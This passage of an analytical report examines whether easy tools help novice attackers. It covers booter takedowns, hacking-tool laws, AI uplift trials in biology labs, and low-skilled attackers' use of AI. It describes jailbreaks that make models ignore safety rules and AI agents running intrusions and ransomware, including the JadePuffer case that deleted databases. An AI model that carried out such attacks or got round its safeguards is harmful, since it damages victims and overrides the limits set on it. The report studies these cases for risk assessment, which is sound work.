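Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks as new booters opened. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, and attacks hardly changed. The first wave may have driven out the less committed operators and left those prepared to keep buying new addresses.

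Even the first wave's effect may be smaller than it looks, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Regression estimates from one set of decoy records show a drop of 39% after the seizures and 37% around Christmas 2021, when there was no wave of seizures. Another set shows a clear drop only in 2022. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

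The NCA also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were dealing with the police. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) finds it puzzling that criminals who distrust each other so much built an industry at all. Fake sites add to that distrust, because customers can no longer be sure who runs a booter. After the NCA revealed the scheme, forum users warned each other about it, and fewer claimed that booters were legal than had five years earlier.

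Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024 and identified 300 users for further action. In May 2025 Polish police arrested four people suspected of running six booters. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which people had used for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks, according to FastNetMon's *DDoS News* (2026). Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026) notes that the department had already seized one of the service's domains in 2022 and would not say whether it had made arrests this time.

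It is unclear how much these later actions reduced attacks. In *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (September 2026), Woollacott reported that attacks might be getting fewer but more intense. He gave police some credit for the fall and attributed the intensity to huge botnets and hijacked cloud servers. We would expect this pattern if police were deterring casual customers more than skilled operators, but it could have other causes.

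### Why novices may be easier to deter

Many booter customers at first believe the attacks are harmless or effectively legal. A warning can correct this mistake, whereas a professional thief already knows theft is a crime. Collier and colleagues think this explains the adverts' success better than fear of punishment does. This explanation also fits Schneier's argument that people who get an ability from a tool miss the lessons in conduct that come with training.

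Novices also have fewer ways around an obstacle. Visitors to the seized sites had taken few precautions. Fewer than 3% of visits came through a public proxy, which hides a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. About three-quarters of visitors' internet addresses appeared at only one of the sites, so many visitors may not have known where else to go.

Turnover also affects how quickly deterrence reduces the number of attackers. Suppose 1,000 people start using booters each month and each loses interest after three months, so that 3,000 are active at any time. If adverts put off half of the newcomers, the number of active users falls to 1,500 within three months. If the 3,000 were instead professionals who each stayed for five years, with 50 joining each month, putting off half of the recruits would take five years to halve their number. High turnover would help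 explain why the British adverts worked quickly and why their effect faded once the adverts stopped.

Evidence from other online crime also suggests that harsher punishment would not reduce the number of attackers. One study of online drug markets found that sales seemed to rise after a widely reported sentence. Some hackers are proud of getting into trouble with the law, so a frightening message could attract the people it is meant to deter. Warnings about booters avoid some of that risk, and they don't give a curious teenager a criminal record.

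### Can lawmakers ban the tools?

Closing a booter doesn't stop people from running attack programs themselves. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that opened for signature in 2001, targets these programs. It requires countries to outlaw making, selling, obtaining or distributing a program designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends it to be used for that purpose. The article exempts authorised security testing and lets countries opt out of most of its requirements.

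Britain set a lower bar for intent. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, it is an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. The maximum sentence is two years. Security researchers objected that anyone who publishes a testing tool such as Metasploit can expect some users to misuse it. To address this, prosecutors are given guidance to consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses and whether its maker sells it through legitimate channels.

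The known British convictions involve people who plainly served criminals. The teenager behind Titanium Stresser admitted a section 3A offence as well as carrying out attacks himself. In 2018 a court jailed a man for two years for running a website where criminals could check whether antivirus software would detect their programs. The law is useful in such cases because prosecutors don't have to prove what each customer did.

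Germany's version, section 202c of the criminal code, took effect in 2007 and covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Researchers objected that a program has no inherent purpose, since people can use the same password cracker to test a company's security or to break into its systems. Some took their tools offline or moved their websites abroad. The editor of a computer magazine reported himself to prosecutors for distributing security tools on a disc, and they declined to charge him. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law covers a program only if its developer intended it for crime, so ordinary dual-use tools fall outside it.

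Some evidence suggests that the Budapest Convention reduces attacks. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, estimated that enforcing it cut denial-of-service attacks on a country by at least 11.8%, though some attacks moved to other countries. They found no such effect in countries that had opted out of international cooperation. The estimate covers the whole treaty, so it doesn't show that banning tools caused the drop.

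Export controls target a different group of users. In December 2013 the roughly 40 countries that coordinate their export rules under the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Governments mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive states.

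When the United States proposed its own export rules in 2015, security companies protested that the wording would cover ordinary defensive work. A researcher might need an export licence before telling a foreign software maker about a flaw. Google warned that it could need thousands of licences. The US government withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. American rules with similar exemptions took effect in March 2022.

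Enforcement of export controls has concentrated on surveillance companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls don't apply to software that anyone can freely download, so a novice can still get Metasploit or Mirai's published code.

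## How much does AI help novices in biology experiments?

AI models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but in a laboratory they helped only modestly, if at all. Those models are now well out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. The company can't say with confidence whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make known biological or chemical weapons, so it cautiously assumes that it can. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model's November successor is offered under two names. The public gets it as Fable, with safeguards against biological misuse, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use it as Mythos.

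### How an uplift trial works

For the crossbow or the exploit kit, we have to infer from records how much the tool helped. With AI, researchers can measure this in an uplift trial. They recruit people with similar experience and randomly assign them to two groups, so any difference in ability between the groups should be due to chance. One group gets AI and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. The researchers also state in advance which result will count as success. Otherwise they could try twenty measures and report the one that happened to favour AI.

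The control group needs internet access because a would-be attacker without AI still has search engines, textbooks and videos. Anthropic argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative. If the control group had nothing to consult, the measured benefit of AI would include the benefit of information that anyone can look up.

Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio:

*uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without it*

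A ratio of 1.5 can mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which adds ten successes per hundred people, or from 2% to 3%, which adds one. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* applies the same design to computer attacks, with 157 participants.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research group Active Site paid 153 people to work alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they had some scientific background.

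The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

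The stated outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: the team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI looked most useful for growing cells. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out everyone who gave up. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

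Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, a core task in which participants join pieces of DNA. AI therefore seems to have helped people start and get further, though it did not help more of them finish.

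### Why nine finishers settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a few more could have reversed the main result. If three more people in the AI group had completed them, that group's success rate would have been 9.1%, or 1.38 times the other group's rate instead of 0.79 times. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

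The team had planned for far more successes than occurred. With so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't rule out that AI helped.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome stated in advance. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, and a very large one from these AI models looks unlikely.

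Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave about ten employees with no laboratory experience a basic task with bacteria. The results also gave some sign that AI helped, but ten people are too few to establish this.

### Much larger gains on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a desk. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts attempted.

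That last comparison favors the novices, because they had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The study was also small, with 57 participants, and did not assign them fully at random. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds typically did one task each.

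The success rate can also be low even when the ratio is large. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. At those rates, the simple ratio is 3.4, somewhat below the headline figure, and novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gain in planning. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but without a control group's success rate, we can't tell how much AI helped.

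### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post about the Active Site trial by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But a person in a laboratory also has to keep equipment sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if much of what they lacked was easier to show than to describe.

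Models have trouble with some of this expertise themselves. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested how well models reason about and modify laboratory procedures, found that they were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at tasks that called for an expert's intuition about which approach was best.

Some tacit knowledge takes much longer to acquire than the rest. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports these estimates, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Jia and colleagues also point to the thousands of students who learn laboratory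 skills every year, but most of those students have teachers. Basic competence also doesn't guarantee success at a larger project, as the professionals at Stepnogorsk found.

The newest analysis of the trial attributes part of the failure to the models' advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The study looked at the molecular cloning task, which began with choosing materials, a step that a person could do entirely on a computer. The original records counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method.

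Twelve people completed the task. That is a success rate of 21% out of 56, which makes the hands-on work look very hard, or 41% out of the 29 who chose well. The second figure is probably too generous, because people who chose well may also have been more careful with their hands. Even so, bad advice evidently stopped some participants before their manual skill was tested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though better advice does not show what novices would do with it.

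Novices also got less help from the models than they could have. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and heavier AI users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored novices using them. Between the trial's second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

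Machines may eventually replace some of the manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA procedure. The model corrected its code using the error messages, and all three runs succeeded. A robot like this would lower the skill a user needs, but the user would have to buy it and set it up.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated how the two groups would do. They greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks. Their predictions imply an uplift of 2.25, which the trial's wide confidence interval does not exclude, so their clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the work would be for novices, with or without AI.

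According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. If laboratory skill were the only thing preventing such outbreaks, we would expect a rise closer to fivefold, so the forecasters evidently thought that other obstacles mattered too. Their estimates of the risk converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The new evidence may have persuaded them, but people also tend to move towards the views of a group.

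Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots to find out how often novices succeed unaided, or longer trials so that more novices have time to finish. They also recommend recording progress step by step, because counting only those who finish can miss help that AI gave along the way. Trials also need to be run and published quickly. Active Site collected its last data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by the end of that year several generations of newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

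### Does help for trained people matter more?

Many researchers worry less about complete novices than about people who already know some biology. Suppose a novice has a one in 100,000 chance of completing a dangerous project and AI doubles it, while a trained person has a one in 100 chance and AI raises it by half. The novice's chance grows by a larger proportion, but AI adds 500 times as much to the trained person's chance. AI would therefore add more successes among trained people unless at least 500 novices tried for every trained person who did.

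The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The Active Site trial found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but it could check this for only one task, and none of its participants had much experience.

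In a newer exercise, part of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without AI, so the exercise could not test this.

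In another test, some of Anthropic's science fellows tried to plan a harmful project with the model's help. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible and found significant gaps in them. Anthropic observed that people who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, defined as saving an expert meaningful time.

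Developers have become more worried about skilled users during 2026. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and in August it wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic is judging its own products, and it has reasons both to seem cautious and to advertise what its models can do. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already assumes its models can help people with basic training, so the company's assessments now focus on whether the models can replace or speed up experts.

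Real cases offer limited support for the same conclusion. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises five cases in which scientists, not novices, used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. But such research can also have a legitimate purpose, and we can't infer from five cases from one company how common it is.

Laboratory work is a bottleneck for trained people too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report found that researchers used AI a great deal but that it helped them less in the laboratory.

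### What a trial leaves out

An uplift trial measures only part of the chance of success, which is one of the four factors in expected harm. It can't measure how many people would want to use the skill for an attack. Active Site's participants volunteered for paid, legal work, earned a bonus for completing the programme, and had no reason to hide what they were doing. An attacker who fears arrest may work more slowly and ask fewer questions, although a determined one could keep trying for years instead of the trial's eight weeks.

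Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would have to obtain these, and suppliers that screen DNA orders might refuse an order or report it. The trial also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even the nine participants who finished did not show that they could carry out a whole project.

The trial also lacked detection by AI companies, because it ran with the models' filters off. It was therefore a better test of what the models could do than of what the public could get from them. The filters at the time may not have made much difference. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. Developers have since added stronger safeguards, and Anthropic blocked the activity in the five cases Gounder describes.

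Finally, no trial includes the response to an attack. Doctors may recognise an outbreak early, and health authorities can isolate patients and distribute treatments or vaccines, all of which reduce the damage from a successful attack. AI may help them too. The generalists in Anthropic's crop exercise used the model to plan a defence.

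## What have attackers with little skill done with AI?

Attackers with little skill have used AI to write scripts, plan break-ins and, in at least one likely case, run most of an extortion attempt. Their best-documented successes came against poorly protected computers. Researchers who read hacking forums up to the end of 2025 found little sign that AI had made novices more capable, but security companies reported more serious cases in 2026. The biology trials had comparison groups, but almost none of this evidence does, so it is hard to tell what these attackers could have done without AI.

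### Advice or action

An AI model can advise an attacker or do the attacker's work. If it only explains an error or drafts a script, the attacker still has to run the script, read the result and decide what to try next. The model can do those steps itself when it works through an agent, a program that lets it issue commands and see the results. This should help novices more than advice does, because the model handles the points where they would otherwise get stuck.

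In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 report for the security firm Bitdefender, Baciu similarly distinguishes three kinds of attack. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malicious program. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers use a model to build their tools faster. In an AI-operated attack, the model chooses commands during the break-in and adjusts them as it goes.

The attackers in the best-known early case of AI carrying out a cyberattack were skilled. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used Claude "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves", as quoted by Trend Micro. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source security tools and broke into government and infrastructure systems in several countries.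 The group had to build this setup itself, so the case is weak evidence about novices.

### What hackers told one another

Hughes and colleagues looked for the effects of AI in conversations on underground forums. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept 97,895 threads that started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two researchers read and classified about 3,200 of these threads, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.

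They compared their findings with two imagined futures. The milder one is "vibercrime", named after vibe coding, in which a person tells an AI in plain language what a program should do and pays little attention to the code. In this future, skilled criminals would become somewhat more productive, and more beginners would join in and fill the market with fragile tools they did not understand, but the business of cybercrime would stay much the same.

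The more extreme future is the "stand-alone complex", a name borrowed from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. AI agents would replace most of a criminal gang, so one person could run an operation that now depends on several rented services. In vibercrime, AI would help a booter's operator fix the website. In a stand-alone complex, it would also take over the dull work of replacing servers, collecting payments and answering customers.

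Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices on the forums were using chatbots to build working attack tools by the end of 2025. Novices still preferred ready-made scripts, which people sold or gave away on the same forums. Several users warned that a person has to know enough to ask the right question and notice a wrong answer. When one user explained how to disguise a malicious program with a chatbot's help, another joked that such methods would make security analysts' work easy. Experienced programmers did save time with AI, mostly on ordinary coding and often for legal jobs or hobbies.

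Earlier deskilling helps explain this. Script kiddies could already download working programs, so their alternative to AI was a free script rather than years of study.

Sellers on the forums also advertised "dark AI", chatbots they said they had adapted for crime. Many people asked for free access, but few described doing anything useful with them. The apparent makers of one product admitted that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules. By late 2024 users were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because no company can change the copy on a user's computer, but they found these models slower and less capable.

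Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety limits discourage novices even though determined people can get around them. They describe their paper as a critical one and seem surprised by this result, which makes it somewhat more convincing. But the conclusion applies only to the models available up to 2025.

AI spread faster in schemes that relied more on writing or pictures than on hacking. Forum users used it to mass-produce blogs for advertising money, write e-books to sell, and make the messages and voices in romance scams more convincing. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of to them. In 2023, one seller offered fake nudes of real women for a dollar an image. Most of the money-making schemes still took a lot of editing and supervision.

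The researchers found no market for AI agents that could run booters or botnets. They accept that successful criminals may keep quiet, but argue that if such tools worked well, somebody would be selling them. This is a good argument about products that novices have to buy, but it is weaker for an ordinary AI subscription, because someone who gets what they need from a mainstream coding agent has no reason to visit a criminal seller. When forum users asked for some kinds of automation, others told them to use the mainstream products.

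### Novices in hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, entrants attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues gave an AI assistant to 41 people in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Twenty-two of the participants had little or no security expertise.

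Novices tended to write vague requests and leave out details the model needed. Some repeated the same request, hoping for a correct answer. Others with little or no background used the assistant to learn the concepts they lacked, then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted. People with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience scored competitively. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person said they had solved with AI, so these people were not complete beginners.

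The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The best of twelve combinations of agent and model scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $96 to run. Much of what limited the novices was therefore how they used AI, as in the biology experiments, where models alone often outscored the novices using them. A contest is easier than a real attack in that every challenge has a solution and nobody is trying to throw the intruder out.

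*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student, who co-wrote the paper, for almost a year. She had about six years of experience with computer systems but none with hacking. She used an AI agent on five challenges from an Austrian contest, and the researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the contest's challenges. They concluded that the agent made it easier for her to start because it gave her an overview and a structure to follow. The study can't establish how much AI helps novices in general, because it followed only one motivated student and only 31% of the comparison group said they had no experience of using AI in their work.

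Neither study had a group working without AI under the same conditions, as RAND's trial of computer attacks did, so neither can measure uplift.

### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the clearest real case of a low-skilled attacker using AI. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in the firewalls' software.

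The attacker then used information from the firewalls to enter the networks behind them, and in several organisations took the complete database of account credentials. The attacker planned with the help of at least two commercial AI services, which also wrote many of the scripts. In one case the attacker gave a model a map of a victim's network and asked for a step-by-step plan for getting further into it. Amazon knows this because the attacker left plans, code and victims' data on a server that anyone could read, which is a sign of inexperience.

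Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions differed from the plan, or work out why an exploit had failed. The attacker noted repeated failures against computers whose owners had installed patches or closed unused connections, and usually then moved on to an easier target.

AI may have helped less with breaking in than the number of firewalls suggests. Mirai was already trying common passwords on devices around the world in 2016, without AI. AI probably helped more once the attacker was inside, because networks differ and one fixed program is less likely to work on all of them. AWS also observed that so many custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced team, so AI seems to have taken the place of extra people as well as knowledge.

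### Ransomware with an AI operator

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI model from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes an agent that entered one server through a known flaw and searched it for passwords. It also attacked a separate company database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. The agent wrote comments in its code explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely do in commands they will use once. After one failed login, it found the cause and sent a working fix 31 seconds later.

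Fast retries can greatly increase a novice's chance of completing an attack. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, a novice with a 50% chance at each step had about a 3% chance of finishing. With three attempts per step, the chance of getting through each step rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 51%. This overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that each attempt is independent. If the owner has fixed the flaw, for example, every attempt to use it will fail.

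The attack was less automated than the announcement suggested. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark said a human had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the initial credentials. That person had already done some of the work that could stop a novice.

The extortion also seems to have been botched. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in technical documentation. The address has also received real payments, and Clark could not tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or the attacker controlled it. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes an analyst, Aaron Walton, who thought the human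 operator looked like an amateur.

If Walton is right, JadePuffer is strong evidence that an agent can let an unskilled person do serious damage. But the model may have made the mistakes, in which case they show that the operator failed to supervise it, not that he lacked skill. The victim also lost the data despite the mistakes. An attacker who can't return the data may earn less, though, and have less reason to try again. Sysdig has since reported that JadePuffer used ransomware built to destroy AI models, so it evidently did try again.

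Bitdefender's case from September 2026 involved more experienced criminals. They were customers of 3AM, a ransomware rental service that researchers first noticed in 2023. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* that over ten days the attackers broke into the network of a group of British schools, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them.

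Bitdefender inferred the use of AI mainly from timing. When a command failed, the next version arrived 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Starting a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks a person was choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a model writing from memory instead of from the manual.

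Baciu never saw the model and could not rule out that it was only an adviser, with a person copying its suggestions by hand. Someone who had prepared several versions of a command in advance could also have worked at that pace, although this would not explain the other signs. Bitdefender said that the criminals already had the skill and money the attack required. AI seems to have saved them tedious work, so the case is poor evidence that it makes novices more capable. The company expects more attacks of this mixed kind in 2027.

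### What Anthropic saw in its banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

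Successful attacks may not have risen by the same proportion, because the score is a sum and a person who built working malware could rate highly without any known victim. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. But they saw fewer users asking for help with building malware or writing phishing messages, and more asking for help with work inside a network they had already entered. The newcomers to this work included people of low and middling skill.

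A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). Squaring that figure suggests that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in risk. One would expect a weak correlation if AI let less skilled people do dangerous things.

The weak correlation could also come from how Anthropic chose the accounts. It studied only users whom it had caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Novices who achieved nothing and experts who hid their purpose well were less likely to be included. Similarly, height matters a great deal for becoming a professional basketball player, but it is a poor guide to which professionals score most. Skill could therefore still be important among everyone who tries to misuse AI.

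Most of the 832 users still wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Four-fifths had used Claude Code, an agent, but they did not necessarily let it run an attack.

### Why do the sources disagree?

Forum researchers and incident investigators see different people. Suppose that 10,000 novices try to attack computers with AI and ten succeed. The researchers could accurately describe thousands of disappointed users, and the investigators could accurately describe ten alarming cases. Open forums also leave out private groups and people who never discuss their crimes, while incident reports leave out attacks that failed early or went unnoticed.

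The dates differ too. The forum records end in December 2025, a month before the firewall campaign began, and Hughes and colleagues warned that a major innovation in 2026 could change the situation. But the dates don't fully explain the difference, because most of Anthropic's study covers the same period as the last year of forum posts. During those months, scepticism about AI grew on the forums, while Anthropic's investigators were finding riskier users.

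Commercial interests may account for some of the difference. Sysdig and Bitdefender sell protection against attacks like those they described, and Amazon sells both security and AI services. University papers may not be independent either. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew a working paper that linked about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Executives of a security company had co-written it, and outside experts said it contained no evidence. Hughes and colleagues also have leanings, since they criticise the AI industry's hype at length and advise policymakers not to panic.

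Anthropic can see what its users typed, which outside investigators usually can't. But it sees only its own customers, so it can't track people who switched to a rival's model or an open-weight one. It often doesn't know whether an attack worked. It selected the 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned, so they don't show how common misuse is.

The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile if we distinguish AI that gives advice from AI agents that act. Advice seems to have added little for novices who already had ready-made tools. Agents may add much more, as the contest results and JadePuffer suggest, but the evidence is recent and comes from few cases, mostly involving badly protected systems.

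Novices would not need to set up an attack agent themselves if someone sold one ready to use, as exploit kit developers once did with exploits. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026) reported that the trade in criminal chatbots and stolen access to AI services grew rapidly in the first half of 2026. The firm had not yet seen anyone selling a packaged kit of attack agents, and it considered the agents' work unreliable. But it expected that within six to twelve months agents would change how people who rent ransomware operate.

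## Do easy tools favour attackers, and for how long?

Easy tools tend to favour attackers until defenders can repair most of the weaknesses the tools exploit. In 2026 AI made software flaws much easier to find, but many owners still took months to install fixes. Earlier defences took from about ten years to more than 250 to become common.

### From Jervis to Slayton

The political scientist Robert Jervis laid the foundations of offense-defense theory in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe. As Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Jervis suggested two ways to judge how easy it is to attack. One is to compare what an investment achieves in attack and in defence, and the other is to measure how much a state gains by striking first. The easier it is to attack,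 the more states fear each other and the more tempted they are to strike first.

Most later writers kept only the comparison of attackers' and defenders' investments. That is also the more useful measure for easy tools, because someone who hires a booter, a service that knocks people offline, is not in an arms race with the target.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann answered critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

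Other critics doubt that a technology has a fixed balance between attack and defence. The same kind of light gun helped Siena's defenders shoot from their bastions and helped bandits threaten travellers. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) counts geography and human factors as part of the balance, along with technology.

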